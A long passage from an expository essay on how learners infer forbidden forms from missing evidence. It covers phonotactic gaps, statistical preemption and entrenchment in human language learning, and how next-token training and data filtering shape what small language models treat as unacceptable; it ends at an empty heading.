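South Bolivian Quechua is a hard test for this approach. Its vowels *e* and *o* appear near uvular consonants, which speakers make at the very back of the mouth and linguists write with a *q*, while *i* and *u* appear elsewhere. In *q'epi*, "to carry", the first vowel is *e* because it follows a uvular, and the second is *i* because no uvular is near. A uvular on either side allows an *e*, so a learner who hears only finished words has to look at three sounds at a time to see where *e* is forbidden.

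There are many more possible sequences of three sounds than of two, and a vocabulary of modest size can't include them all. In *Beyond bigrams for surface-based phonotactic models*, Wilson and Gallagher (2016) examined more than 1,100 native Quechua roots that they had checked with a speaker. More than 140 vowel-consonant-vowel sequences, among them *ali*, *ilu* and *uni*, never occur in the roots, although they break no known rule and both sound pairs in each one do occur. Over half of the three-sound sequences that occur appear only once. Logan Swanson's *The Bottom-Up Factor Inference Algorithm* reports that Wilson and Gallagher later counted all types of three-sound sequence and found 2,966 legal ones, of which only 1,472 were attested, and 32,971 illegal ones. A Quechua learner must accept about 1,500 sequences they have never met and reject more than 30,000 others.

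Wilson and Gallagher compared two programs. The first stores every sequence of up to three sounds in its training words. From *q'epi*, for example, it stores *q'ep* and *epi*, among others. It accepts a new word only if it has stored all the word's sequences. The second is a version of Hayes and Wilson's program that uses feature classes and the gain test. To make the comparison fair, Wilson and Gallagher allowed it only constraints that no training word broke, and had it reject any word that broke one. Both programs could also process some of a word's sounds separately from the rest, for instance only its vowels and the consonants made at the back of the mouth.

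In three sets of simulations, both programs rejected all the illegal test words. The feature-based program accepted all the legal ones, but the memorising program accepted only 55% to 57% of them. It had treated accidental gaps as systematic, as one would expect of a learner that assumes every missing pattern is forbidden.

A test on real words would have made this much harder to notice. When Wilson and Gallagher held back more than 880 real Quechua forms from training, the memorising program rejected only 30 to 39 of them and the feature-based program rejected two at most. Real words mostly reuse familiar sequences, so a learner can accept most of them while wrongly excluding nearly half of what the language permits. According to Swanson, the high scores should also be discounted because the training list contained each root four times, on its own and with three different endings, so many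 roots in the held-back words had also appeared in training.

Wilson and Gallagher classified the "legal" test words by the known restrictions, and Swanson points out that no native speaker checked them. If Quechua has restrictions that linguists have missed, accepting all of these words would be a mistake. The illegal words were also fairly easy to reject, since looking at just one part of each word was enough to exclude 89% of them.

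In their 2018 article, *Accidental Gaps and Surface-Based Phonotactic Learning*, Wilson and Gallagher explain why the feature-based program does better. Real restrictions typically leave whole classes of sequences missing, more than chance would explain, while accidental gaps tend to be isolated and to involve rare sounds. Wilson and Gallagher conclude that a learner needs both features and statistics, because programs that lacked either did worse.

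### Does the learner have to count?

Linguists at Stony Brook University and San José State University dispute half of that conclusion. *Phonotactic Learning with Structure, Not Statistics* (2026) reports that a program called BUFIA, which uses features but no statistics, does equally well on the same Quechua data.

BUFIA starts with the most general patterns, such as "any vowel", and works towards more specific ones. If a pattern occurs anywhere in the training words, the program checks narrower versions of it. Otherwise, it bans the pattern and skips the narrower versions, which the ban already covers. In a language without adjacent vowels, for example, BUFIA would ban "vowel, vowel" without checking *ai* or *ia*. The program doesn't calculate how often a pattern would be expected to occur.

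This procedure could still ban *ali* if it reached specific enough patterns. Swanson describes settings that help prevent this, such as limiting the size of patterns or requiring each new ban to exclude at least ten sequences that earlier bans allow. An isolated gap is too small to meet the second requirement. BUFIA can therefore do without expected counts partly because it can instead measure a gap's size by how many different sequences a ban would cover.

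Swanson's team chose the settings by trying them on half of the test words, including words already labelled as illegal, and then measured performance on the other half. Wilson and Gallagher also tuned their program. Children have no list of illegal words, so neither result shows how a learner with only positive examples would find suitable settings. But both sides agree that a learner needs features, and the memorising program's poor score supports this.

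### Patterns that speakers ignore

These comparisons test programs against a linguist's description of Quechua, whereas Stefan Frisch and Bushra Zawaydeh (2001) tested speakers of Arabic directly. Most Arabic words are built on a root of consonants, and roots tend not to contain two consonants made in the same part of the mouth. Speakers rated how much invented words sounded like Arabic words. They gave lower ratings to words that broke this restriction than to matched words whose consonant combinations were missing from the vocabulary only by accident. The speakers had heard neither kind before, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the difference.

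The Arabic restriction is natural in that similar consonants close together are hard to pronounce and to tell apart. Speakers seem much less sensitive to patterns without such a basis, even strong ones. In *The Surfeit of the Stimulus*, Becker, Ketrez and Nevins (2011) studied Turkish nouns that end in *p*, *t*, *ç* (pronounced *ch*) or *k*. In some, the final consonant changes before a vowel. With a possessive ending, *gurup* ("group") becomes *gurubu*, but *sop* ("clan") becomes *sopu*. The Turkish patterns are tendencies rather than strict gaps, but they raise the same question of which regularities a learner picks up.

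In a dictionary of 3,002 such nouns, Becker and his co-authors found that several properties predict whether the consonant changes. It usually stays the same in words of one syllable and changes in about 60% of longer ones. The type of consonant and the preceding vowel also matter a good deal. On one standard measure, vowel height (how high the tongue is) predicts the change about twice as well as word length. Among nouns ending in *ç*, the change is 30 percentage points more common after vowels made at the back of the mouth.

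The researchers then gave 24 Turkish speakers 72 invented nouns and had them choose between two possessive forms of each. The speakers' choices followed the dictionary patterns for word length and type of consonant, but the vowel had no detectable effect. The evidence that speakers ignore the vowel is better for height than for backness. In the dictionary, backness mattered mainly for nouns ending in *ç*, and only 12 of the invented nouns ended that way, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Becker and his colleagues argue that people are born with limits on which sounds can affect one another. They know of no language in which the height or backness of a vowel changes the voicing of a consonant next to it.

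English speakers also ignore many statistically real gaps. Hayes and White (2013), in *Phonological Naturalness and Phonotactic Learning*, ran Hayes and Wilson's program on the English vocabulary and found that it learned many constraints with no apparent basis in pronunciation or parallel in other languages. One bans the middle consonant of *measure* before a stressed vowel followed by a consonant such as *p*, *d* or *s*. They chose ten of these odd constraints and had speakers rate 40 invented words. Ten words broke the odd constraints, ten broke natural constraints that the program had weighted similarly, and 20 served as controls. Breaking a natural constraint strongly affected the ratings, while breaking an odd one had a weak effect at best.

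The program gave both sets of constraints comparable weights, so by its measure the vocabulary supported them about equally. The difference must therefore come from something the program lacks. Hayes and White conclude that people have a bias towards learning natural patterns.

That bias does not completely prevent people from learning other patterns. In *Lexicon against Naturalness*, Beguš, Nazarov and colleagues note that most patterns researchers have called unnatural are merely unmotivated, because nothing about speech favours or opposes them. They describe a more extreme case in the Tarma dialect of Quechua, where *p* and *k* have often become *b* and *g* between vowels and after other consonants, but not after nasals such as *m* and *n*. In most languages a nasal makes the following consonant more likely to be voiced, since air still escaping through the nose helps keep the vocal cords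 vibrating. The Tarma pattern is the opposite, yet the researchers find signs in borrowed words and word endings that it is active in the language. Their evidence comes from vocabulary and recordings rather than ratings of invented words, so it is less direct than the English and Turkish results.

Two conditions therefore seem to make speakers treat a gap as systematic. First, the missing forms must have had many chances to appear, either because their parts are common or because many different combinations are missing together. This is why a Quechua speaker has little reason to reject *ali*. Second, the edge of the gap must match a category the learner already uses for that kind of restriction. Turkish speakers constantly pay attention to whether a vowel is at the front or back of the mouth, because it determines the vowels in their suffixes, but they don't seem to use it to decide whether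 a *p* should become a *b*.

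## Learning a restriction from the forms that are used instead

The counts in the last section measured how surprising a missing sound sequence was, but not what speakers said in its place. With whole sentences, the replacement can matter a great deal. English speakers dislike "The magician disappeared the rabbit," even though it is easy to understand and *hide* can be used the same way. They say "The magician made the rabbit disappear" instead.

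In preemption, a learner repeatedly hears one form in situations where another would have suited at least as well, and concludes that the other is not available. Linguists widely accept that children give up *goed* in this way, because they hear *went* wherever they might have expected *goed*. Entrenchment is simpler. Every familiar use of a verb makes new uses of it less acceptable, whether or not they mean the same thing as the new ones.

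Under entrenchment, "The rabbit disappeared" is evidence against "The magician disappeared the rabbit". Under preemption, only "The magician made the rabbit disappear" is, because "The rabbit disappeared" leaves out the magician and so doesn't mean the same thing. Both accounts predict that people will reject "disappeared the rabbit" and mind "vanished the rabbit" less, since *vanish* is the rarer verb in both kinds of sentence. *Learning What NOT to Say* (Boyd and Goldberg, 2011) found that "make something disappear" is about ten times as common as "make something vanish" in a large collection of American texts.

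Entrenchment and preemption make different predictions about *swim*. People use this common verb very often without an object, and hardly ever to describe transporting somebody. Entrenchment therefore predicts that "The lifeguard swam the children to shore" will sound bad, and worse than the same sentence with the rare verb *backstroked*. Preemption doesn't predict this, because English has no standard alternative that listeners would have heard instead.

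*Judgment evidence for statistical preemption* (Robenalt and Goldberg, 2015) tested whether having an agreed alternative wording makes unusual uses of common verbs sound worse than those of rare verbs. First, 40 people suggested better wordings for sentences that used 14 pairs of common and rare verbs in unusual ways. For half of the sentences, an average of 14 out of 20 people suggested the same wording, while for the other half only two or three did. Another 108 people then rated the original sentences from 1 to 5. Where there was an agreed alternative, sentences with the common verb scored about 0.3 points lower than those with the rare verb, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Where there was none, the common verb had no such disadvantage. The contrast between the two sets of sentences was significant.

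The two sets also differed in construction, since all the sentences without an agreed alternative described someone causing something to move. A second experiment used only sentences that described someone causing something to move, and found the same pattern.

A subtler version of entrenchment uses expected counts, as Hayes and Wilson did for sounds. Boyd and Goldberg describe Anatol Stefanowitsch's proposal about why nobody says "Dad said Sue something nice". In a collection of texts with 136,551 verbs, *say* occurs 3,333 times and the pattern in "told Sue something" occurs 1,824 times. If the two combined freely, *say* would be expected in that pattern about 45 times (3,333 × 1,824 / 136,551). It never occurs there, so a learner could infer that the combination is forbidden. Boyd and Goldberg object that the same calculation would rule out acceptable sentences that combine a common verb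 with a common pattern for the first time. It also doesn't help with a rare verb in a rare pattern, which was the difficulty with *defenestrate*.

### Asleep cows and ablim hamsters

Boyd and Goldberg studied preemption using a small class of English adjectives. A man can be asleep, but "the asleep man" sounds wrong, and *afraid*, *alive* and *afloat* also sound wrong before a noun. Meaning can't explain the restriction, because "the sleeping man" is fine, and sound alone can't explain it either, because "the astute man" is fine. Each of the restricted adjectives consists of *a-* and a related stem, while *astute* can't be divided this way. History also helps to explain the restriction. *Asleep* comes from the Old English phrase *on sleep*, and such phrases don't go before nouns, but few speakers know this history.

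In each of three experiments, students saw pairs of labeled animals on a screen, such as one cow labeled *asleep* and another labeled *vigilant*. One animal moved to a star, and the student had to say which, using its exact label. The student could answer either "the asleep cow" or "the cow that's asleep". The 16 test scenes used four real a-adjectives, four near-synonyms such as *sleepy*, four invented words that resembled a-adjectives (*ablim*, *adax*, *afraz* and *agask*) and four invented words that did not, such as *chammy*. Another 16 scenes kept students from settling into one type of answer.

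The experiments differed only in the demonstration at the start. In the first, the experimenter used none of the words the students would later need. In the second, the experimenter used two of the invented a-adjectives three times each in sentences like "The pig that was ablim moved to the star". In the third, the sentences were like "The hamster that's ablim and proud of himself moved to the star". English doesn't allow "the proud of himself hamster", so the longer phrase had to follow the noun whether or not *ablim* could come before a noun.

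The table gives the percentage of descriptions in which students put the adjective before the noun.

| Adjective | No demonstration of the word | "that was ablim" | "that's ablim and proud of himself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real a-adjectives (*asleep*) | 20 | 14 | 31 |
| Their near-synonyms (*sleepy*) | 78 | 90 | 94 |
| Invented a-adjectives (*ablim*) | 62 | 24 | 89 |
| Other invented adjectives (*chammy*) | 88 | 94 | 99 |

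Hearing six sentences was enough to make students avoid "the ablim pig" nearly as much as "the asleep cow". Students also avoided this word order with the two invented a-adjectives the experimenter had not used. They put those before the noun 28% of the time, compared with 20% for the two they had heard, and the difference was not significant.

In the third experiment, students heard invented a-adjectives after a noun just as often, but still put them before nouns. Simple entrenchment predicts the same effect in both experiments, since the number of uses was the same. The students seem to have attributed the word order to "proud of himself" and learned nothing about *ablim* from it. Boyd and Goldberg compare this with research on 14-month-old infants, who watched an adult switch on a light with her head. Most infants later copied her if her hands had been free, but most used their own hands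 if she had been holding a blanket around herself.

These results come from three separate groups of about 20 adults, who already knew the restriction on *asleep*. Even without a demonstration, they put *ablim* before a noun less often than *chammy*. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how adults assign a new word to a restricted class than of how children discover that the class is restricted.

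### Yang's positive evidence

Yang (2015), in *Negative Knowledge from Positive Evidence*, argues that children could not learn the restriction by preemption, because they almost never hear the kind of sentence Boyd and Goldberg used. In about 180,000 utterances addressed to English-speaking children, Yang found only 65 with an adjective in a relative clause, roughly one in 2,800. Those 65 utterances contained 46 different adjectives, so most adjectives appeared in a relative clause at most once.

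A child who still relied on this evidence would make many mistakes. Of the 18 adjectives that appeared in relative clauses but never before a noun, 12 can go before a noun, including *careful* and *annoying*. Meanwhile, nine of the 12 a-adjectives in the speech Yang examined never appeared in relative clauses. Yang adds that preemption should also work in reverse, so a child who always hears *green* before nouns would wrongly reject "the frog that is green".

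The blog post *indirect negative evidence* (2016) quotes Yang's more general objection, which rests on Zipf's law. A few words and combinations are very common and most are rare, so a form's absence can't rule out the more permissive grammar.

Yang's alternative is that children learn the restriction from phrases they do hear. People say "wide awake", "fast asleep", "right ahead" and "well aware", but not "right nice" or "straight red". The same kind of modifier goes with words of place, as in "right here", and with phrases, as in "right in the penalty box". Such words and phrases also don't go before a noun. Nobody says "the here delivery" or "the behind the fence dog". A child who notices that *asleep* takes the same modifiers as *here* could conclude that it can't go before a noun either, without having to notice that nobody says "the asleep man".

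Only some a-adjectives appear with such modifiers in children's experience, so the child also needs a way to decide when a pattern covers a whole class. Under Yang's proposed Tolerance Principle, a rule that could apply to N words is productive (speakers will extend it to new words) only if it has at most N / ln N exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from a calculation of processing time, based on evidence that stored exceptions slow down the use of the rule. English has about 120 irregular verbs, so adding *-ed* can be productive only for someone who knows about 800 verbs or more. When a pattern has too many exceptions, the learner memorises the forms it has heard and doesn't extend the pattern.

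Yang found 12 a-adjectives in 4.3 million words from recordings of children and the adults around them. Eight of the adjectives appeared with a suitable modifier, and at worst the other four are exceptions. The limit on exceptions is 12 / ln 12, or about 4.8, so the child can extend the restriction to all 12 and to new words such as *ablim*. Yang acknowledges that a simple majority vote would give the same answer here, so the case does not specifically support the formula.

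This account also offers another explanation of the experiments. Students may have recognised *ablim* as an a-adjective from its form, and hearing it in a relative clause may have made them more confident. Hearing these clauses may also have primed them to use more relative clauses themselves. In the third experiment, according to Yang, students may have inferred from "ablim and proud" that *ablim* behaves like *proud*, which can go before a noun.

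### What the reply disputes

Goldberg and Boyd (2015), in *A-adjectives, statistical preemption, and the evidence*, reply that priming can't explain why the second and third experiments differed, because students heard equally many relative clauses in both. They also dispute the evidence from modifiers. They searched a 450-million-word collection of American English for adjectives after *right*, *well*, *far* and *straight*. Ordinary adjectives regularly followed these words, as in "far greater" and "far worse", but the only a-adjective that did was "aware", with 1,591 occurrences of "well aware". But their search did not cover *wide*, *fast* or *sound*, so it missed "wide awake" and "fast asleep", which both support Yang.

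The choice of words for Yang's list matters more. Goldberg and Boyd point out that *across*, *around*, *away*, *apart* and *ahead* are normally classified as words of place, not adjectives. All five are among the eight that supported the rule. Without them, the list has seven a-adjectives, of which three appear with a suitable modifier and four do not. The limit on exceptions for seven words is 7 / ln 7, or about 3.6, so with four the child could no longer extend the restriction. Words of place are also an unreliable guide to the restriction, since some of them can come before a noun, as in "the outside world" and "the inside track".

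Goldberg and Boyd agree that the evidence for preemption is sparse, but they think Yang counted the wrong sentences. Any sentence in which an adjective follows its noun can count as evidence if the speaker could just as well have put the adjective first. "Be careful" does not count against "a careful child", because "Be a careful child" would be a clumsy alternative. This answers the objection about *careful*, but it makes the theory hard to test, because someone has to judge for each sentence what the speaker might otherwise have said. Goldberg and Boyd concede that this is difficult to automate.

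The age at which children learn the restriction provides a further test. Yang found no a-adjective before a noun among some 2,300 uses by children averaging just under three years old, and concluded that they learn it early. (He set aside *alive*, which both children and adults sometimes use that way.) But young children may only be repeating words in the positions where they have heard them, in which case we can't infer that they would reject the positions they don't use. Goldberg and Boyd cite a 2015 experiment by Hao, who gave a version of the star task to children aged six to 17. Those under ten did not put words like *asleep* before nouns significantly less often than words like *sleepy*. If the restriction takes ten years to learn, children have time to hear even rare evidence, and a sample of 4.3 million words is too small to judge by, since some children hear about 45 million by the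 age of four.

Neither side has shown how a child learns the restriction on *asleep*. Hao's result supports slow learning, which is consistent with preemption, but slow learning from modifiers would produce the same delay.

### Untangling the two in natural speech

Studies of real verbs have repeatedly conflicted. *Preemption versus Entrenchment* had children and adults rate errors such as "Daddy giggled the baby". The verb's frequency in the closest alternative, "made the baby giggle" (preemption), did not predict the ratings. Its frequency in all constructions (entrenchment) predicted the ratings of adults and children aged nine to ten, but not clearly those of children aged five to six. Robenalt and Goldberg describe work by the same research group in which entrenchment explained everything that preemption could, and a later study with a larger body of text in which preemption explained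 everything that entrenchment could.

The measures of preemption and entrenchment overlap. Every "made the baby giggle" is also a use of *giggle*, and common verbs tend to score high on both counts. In *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization*, Ambridge, Barak and colleagues (2018) reanalysed earlier studies with better measures. For errors like "She poured the cup with water", each factor almost always predicted the ratings when they tested it alone, but they could rarely separate the two. *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* had the same problem with English, Japanese, Hindi and Hebrew. The results for K'iche', a Mayan language, were less clear because the researchers had little text to count.

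Entrenchment and preemption are easier to separate in verbs with *un-*. Entrenchment would make *unsqueeze* sound wrong because people often hear *squeeze*, while preemption would make it sound wrong because people say *release* instead, and the frequencies of *squeeze* and *release* need not be correlated. Ambridge and his co-authors found separate effects of both in these verbs. Their meta-analysis also found both effects reliable, with preemption apparently growing stronger with age. *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?*, one of the studies of *un-* verbs, found that preemption predicted how bad nine- and ten-year-olds thought the ungrammatical forms were, but that entrenchment appeared only for marginal words such as *unbandage* and *undelete*.

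Experimenters can avoid the overlap by inventing the language. *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* (Samara et al., 2023) reports five such studies with adults and children. Some learners received evidence against a missing combination only through preemption, others only through entrenchment. Learners who received preemption rated the missing combination lower for words they had met in training than for new words, but those who received entrenchment showed no sign of this in any of the five studies. In three of the studies, the data favoured entrenchment having no effect.

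The artificial languages are the cleaner test because the researchers controlled exactly what people heard. But training in these studies is brief, and entrenchment might need years of exposure to a word. The *un-* verbs are some evidence that entrenchment plays a part in natural language. For now, the evidence for preemption is stronger, since it comes from both natural speech and controlled experiments.

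A preempted form can also affect how a learner treats other words. Perek and Goldberg (2017) taught people an artificial language with two constructions, one for strong effects and one for weak effects. When one of the six verbs appeared in a single construction for both meanings, learners became much more reluctant to use that verb and the others in new ways. They still chose constructions by meaning for entirely new verbs.

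### Verbs with missing forms

Some verbs lack a form that speakers need and have no regular substitute for it. The Russian verb *pobedit'*, "to win", is common, but speakers avoid its form for "I will win". Verbs of this type change their last consonant in the first person singular, so *sledit'*, "to follow", becomes *slezhu*. The matching form *pobezhu* and the other candidate, *pobezhdu*, both sound wrong to most speakers, who instead say something like "I will be able to win" or "I will gain a victory". Dozens of other Russian verbs have the same gap.

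Spanish grammars traditionally listed *abolir*, "to abolish", only in forms whose endings begin with *i*, such as *abolimos*, "we abolish". To say "I abolish", a speaker would have to choose between *abolo* and *abuelo*. The second form follows the vowel change in *duermo*, "I sleep", and is also the word for "grandfather".

Preemption explains these gaps poorly because Russian speakers get around *pobezhu* in several ways, whereas *went* always replaces *goed*. Robenalt and Goldberg's results suggest that people would be fairly tolerant of a new form when they don't agree on an alternative. The various substitutes don't seem to preempt the missing form together either, because one of them, "I will be able to", combines with nearly any Russian verb and does not block *slezhu*.

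One competing explanation is uncertainty. Adam Albright has argued that gaps in Spanish arise where speakers can't confidently predict whether a stem will change, especially in verbs they seldom hear. The Tolerance Principle suggests a similar explanation. Suppose a class has 60 verbs, 40 with one change and 20 with another. Under the principle, a productive rule for the class can have at most 60 / ln 60, or about 15, exceptions, so neither change is productive. A speaker then has to hear each verb's form individually, and has no form to use for a verb if they haven't heard it. Such a gap would exist because the speaker has no rule for making the form, even though nothing forbids it.

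Uncertainty doesn't easily explain *pobedit'*, though, because speakers make the same consonant change in *slezhu* without hesitation. Robert Daland, Andrea Sims and Janet Pierrehumbert have argued that Russian speakers learn the gaps verb by verb. In their computer simulations, learners passed gaps on to later generations even without competing forms. Learning a gap this way relies on indirect negative evidence, which a verb as common as *pobedit'* can supply. Such gaps last only while people keep avoiding the form. Spanish speakers have increasingly used the missing forms of *abolir*, and the Royal Spanish Academy now accepts them.

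### What deletion removes

Preemption requires the learner to see something else used where it expected the form. Deleting whole documents usually removes the situations in which this could happen. Suppose someone on a web forum asks how to grow a dangerous virus and another user explains. If a filter discards the entire thread, the learner sees neither the question nor anything in place of the answer. If the question remains and a refusal follows it, the learner can see what people do instead of answering.

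Even then, a reader who reasons like the students who heard that a hamster was "ablim and proud of himself" would not infer from the reply "I don't know" that there is a rule against giving instructions. That reply follows the question just as a refusal does, but the writer's lack of knowledge explains why no instructions appear. Entrenchment could in principle work without the question, since it needs only many harmless uses of the word *virus*, but experiments on people have found less support for it.

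## What next-token training does with a missing form

Training adjusts a language model only in response to tokens that appear in the text. It still affects forms that are missing, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so raising the probability of one token lowers the combined probability of the others. We can calculate how large this effect is and where it occurs from the formula for a single training step.

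### One step of training

At each position the model computes a score z(v) for every token v in its vocabulary, using the context c, which is the text up to that point. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v | c) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the next token in the text is y, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is −log p(y | c), which is small when the model gave y a high probability. Putting the first formula into the second gives

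loss = −z(y) + log Σ exp(z(u)).

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes. The sum contributes p(v | c) for every token, and the term −z(y) contributes −1 for the token that appeared. So the gradient is p(v | c) − 1 for the observed token and p(v | c) for every other token. Training moves each score slightly in the opposite direction, so the observed token's score rises and every other score falls in proportion to its token's probability.

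Suppose the context is "The vase was" and the vocabulary contains only *broken*, *empty* and *dropped*, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table gives the gradient on each score.

| Token that appears | *broken* (0.5) | *empty* (0.3) | *dropped* (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *broken* | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| *empty* | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| *dropped* | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 |

If *broken* appears and we subtract the whole gradient from the scores (a far larger step than real training takes), the probabilities become 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. *Dropped* loses about a third of its probability, although the sentence was not about dropping anything.

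If the three words follow "The vase was" 50, 30 and 20 times in a hundred, these changes balance. *Dropped* receives 80 downward pushes of 0.2 and 20 upward pushes of 0.8, so the total is 16 in each direction. In general, the average gradient on a token is its predicted probability minus its actual frequency in that context, so training settles where the two are equal.

If a filter deletes the 20 sentences with *dropped*, the 80 downward pushes remain and nothing opposes them, so the probability of *dropped* keeps falling. But each push is proportional to the remaining probability, so the fall slows down and the probability never reaches zero. Suppose two tokens start out equally probable in a context where one always appears and the other never does. With the same step size as before, the missing token's probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of text, to about 0.5%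 after the context has occurred 100 times and 0.05% after 1,000.

The missing passive had a much larger effect on the Bayesian learner in the earlier example, which assigned a ban a probability close to 1 after 200 uses without a passive. This was possible because one of its two hypotheses was that nobody ever uses the form. The training step has no such hypothesis and only gradually lowers the form's estimated frequency towards zero.

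### Missing continuations and missing contexts

All these pushes happen only when "The vase was" appears in the text. If the filter deletes all 100 sentences that begin this way, the model never predicts the next word there during training, so the three words receive no gradient in that context.

The model uses the same parameters for every context, so it will still produce probabilities if someone later types "The vase was". Training on "The cup was" or "The vase looked" changes parameters that also affect these predictions. The predictions therefore come from generalisation, and may well favour the continuation that the filter removed.

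A single deletion can leave both kinds of gap. If a filter removes every passive of *drop*, other sentences still contain "The vase was", and training on each of them makes *dropped* less probable after those words. But "The vase was dropped" no longer occurs, so the model gets no direct evidence about what can follow it. The model may give *dropped* a low probability but still continue with "by the movers" when the prompt already includes *dropped*.

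The effect also depends on how the filter works. Deleting one sentence from the middle of a document trains the model to predict the next sentence in its place. On the virus forum from the earlier example, deleting only the dangerous answers would train a model to follow the questions with whatever came next, perhaps a change of subject. Removing the whole document removes the context too. A developer can also leave a passage in place but skip its tokens when computing the loss. The context then still appears, but the skipped tokens don't lower the probability of other continuations.

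These cases correspond fairly well to Hsu and Griffiths's two sampling assumptions. When the context survives, a form's absence from it lowers the form's probability, as under strong sampling. If the context is gone too, the absence has no direct effect and the model's prediction depends on similar material, as under weak sampling. People can switch between the two assumptions, but the loss has no term for how someone selected the text, so how training treats a missing form depends on what the filter happened to leave around it.

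### Passives in models trained on 100 million words

Leong and Linzen tested the combined effect of these pushes on the English passive. They trained five small models with the GPT-2 design (117 million parameters), each from different random starting values, on 100 million words of web text. They measured the passive drop, which is the score of an active sentence minus the score of its passive. They had already collected human ratings for the same sentences, which covered 28 verbs. Ten were ordinary verbs such as *hit* and *know*, and linguists had described the other 18 as resisting the passive.

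The linguists were right about most of these verbs. On a 100-point scale, people rated passive sentences 61.9 points lower than active ones for verbs of duration such as *last*, compared with 8.9 points lower for ordinary verbs of action. But the drop was only 8.4 points for *emit*, *discharge* and similar verbs, which the linguists had also expected to resist the passive.

The models' passive drops closely matched the human ones, with a correlation of about 0.9 across verbs. For individual sentences the correlation was 0.65, well below the ceiling of 0.93 set by the human ratings. A much simpler program, which predicts each word from the previous two, reached 0.68 across verbs. So some of the evidence is in how often short sequences like "was lasted by" occur, but the larger models picked up more than that.

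The match was much weaker on a second set of ratings, covering 475 verbs, that Ben Ambridge and colleagues published in 2016. The correlation was 0.42 across verbs and 0.19 across sentences. Noisier human ratings explain part of this, but the models also made clear mistakes. They underestimated how strongly *last* and *lack* resist the passive, and overestimated how strongly *serve* and *fit* do.

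We can infer little about *defenestrate* even from the correlation of 0.9. Leong and Linzen point out that the verbs with good passives in their test were all fairly common, and the models had probably read many of those passives. A model could do well on this test without being able to tell a passive that is missing by chance from one that English forbids.

Leong and Linzen then changed the training text to find out what the models had relied on. In the original text, *drop* appears in 3,279 active sentences with an object and 1,146 passive ones, a ratio of about three to one. For *last*, the counts are 723 and four, or about 180 to one. They gave *drop* the same ratio as *last* by deleting a few of its active sentences and all but 18 of its passive ones, then trained five new models on the result. They did this for 12 pairings, matching each of four ordinary verbs to each of *last*, *cost*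 and *resemble*.

In every pairing, the ordinary verb's passive became less acceptable, with its passive drop growing by 2 to 4 points on the models' log-probability scale. Other verbs did not change significantly. But only *hit* ended up with about the same passive drop as the verb it imitated, *resemble*, and that was because the drop for *resemble* had unexpectedly shrunk.

The deletions left plenty of contexts like "The vase was", so training still directly lowered the probability of *dropped* at full strength. Something else must have kept the probability of its passive up, and it may have been the verb's meaning. Verbs generally make good passives when they describe a change to their object, as *drop* does in "drop a vase" but *last* does not in "last an hour". A model that has learned this from other verbs could apply it to *drop*.

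To test this, Leong and Linzen replaced ordinary verbs in active sentences with *last*, *cost* and *resemble*. In one altered sentence, a pilot had lasted a bomb into the water. They added no new passives, but the passives of *cost* and *resemble* improved consistently. Those of *last* did not, possibly because only 13% of its uses were active sentences with an object, so even the more extensive of the experiment's two versions changed only 9% of its uses.

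In the final experiment, an invented verb appeared in the models' training data between 0 and 2,000 times, always in the active. Leong and Linzen used another language model, GPT-4o, to write the sentences, then replaced the original verbs with the invented one. Some sentences described events with a strong effect on someone or something, as in "The thief robbed the jewelry store", and others did not, as in "The property bordered the national park". The more often the invented verb appeared in training, the larger its passive drop became.

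The passive drop in this result could have grown only because the active score rose while the passive score stayed the same, since the drop is the difference between the two. Extra active sentences directly make the invented verb more probable in active sentences. The gradient also makes the verb less probable after "The store was" whenever another word appears there, but this happens equally often whether the model has seen the verb ten times or 2,000 times. Sentences with the invented verb did become more probable in general as exposure increased, and by about 1,000 occurrences they scored about as well as the originals with real verbs. The experiment with *drop* is better evidence that the passive score itself fell, since the number of active sentences hardly changed there.

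The results for the invented verb also complicate the account based on meaning. The verb's passive drop was slightly larger when it had appeared in sentences like the one about the thief. The paper counts this as support for an effect of meaning, but the theory predicts that verbs used in such sentences should make better passives. The effect was also barely significant, and each group of models was tested on different sentences. The experiment with *cost* and *resemble* is therefore better evidence for an effect of meaning.

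### When the usual wording helps the unusual one

Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, avoided the problem with differences by scoring only the unacceptable sentence. They studied errors such as "Tommy laughed me", using small models and 26 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. For each of six verbs, they removed sentences like "She made me laugh" from one version of the text, and removed the same number of other uses of the verb, such as "I laughed", from another.

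In people, preemption means that hearing "made me laugh" counts against "laughed me". If the models learned this way, deleting the "made me laugh" sentences should have made "Tommy laughed me" more probable than deleting other uses of *laugh* did. Instead, deleting them generally made the error less probable, which means the usual wording had been making the unusual one more probable.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a connection between the two constructions from verbs that allow both, as in "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil". To check, they scored test sentences just before and after a model trained on a batch of text containing a phrase like "made me laugh". The probabilities of "Tommy made Mary laugh" and "Tommy laughed Mary" tended to rise or fall together.

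This is consistent with the gradient. Training on "Tommy made Mary laugh" makes *laughed* less probable after "Tommy", but it does the same to every other verb except *made*. It also trains the model on *laugh* with someone who causes the laughter, and because parameters are shared, the model can generalise from this to "Tommy laughed Mary". For preemption, a learner would also have to recognise that the speaker could have chosen either wording.

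Wang and colleagues did find some preemption when they removed the "made me laugh" construction for all verbs at once, a total of 7,452 sentences. "Tommy laughed me" then tended to become more probable, though the effect was weak. The results for single verbs also rest on few sentences, since *smile* occurs only 15 times in this construction. When the researchers repeated the experiment with ordinary word endings and tokens that could be parts of words, the effects for *sneeze* and *smile* changed direction. Preemption may also depend on the construction. Wang and colleagues cite *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024), which studied new verbs in sentences like "gave me the book" and "gave the book to me". In that study, how a sentence presented the gift and the recipient predicted how strongly one wording blocked the other.

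### Datives with the evidence removed or reversed

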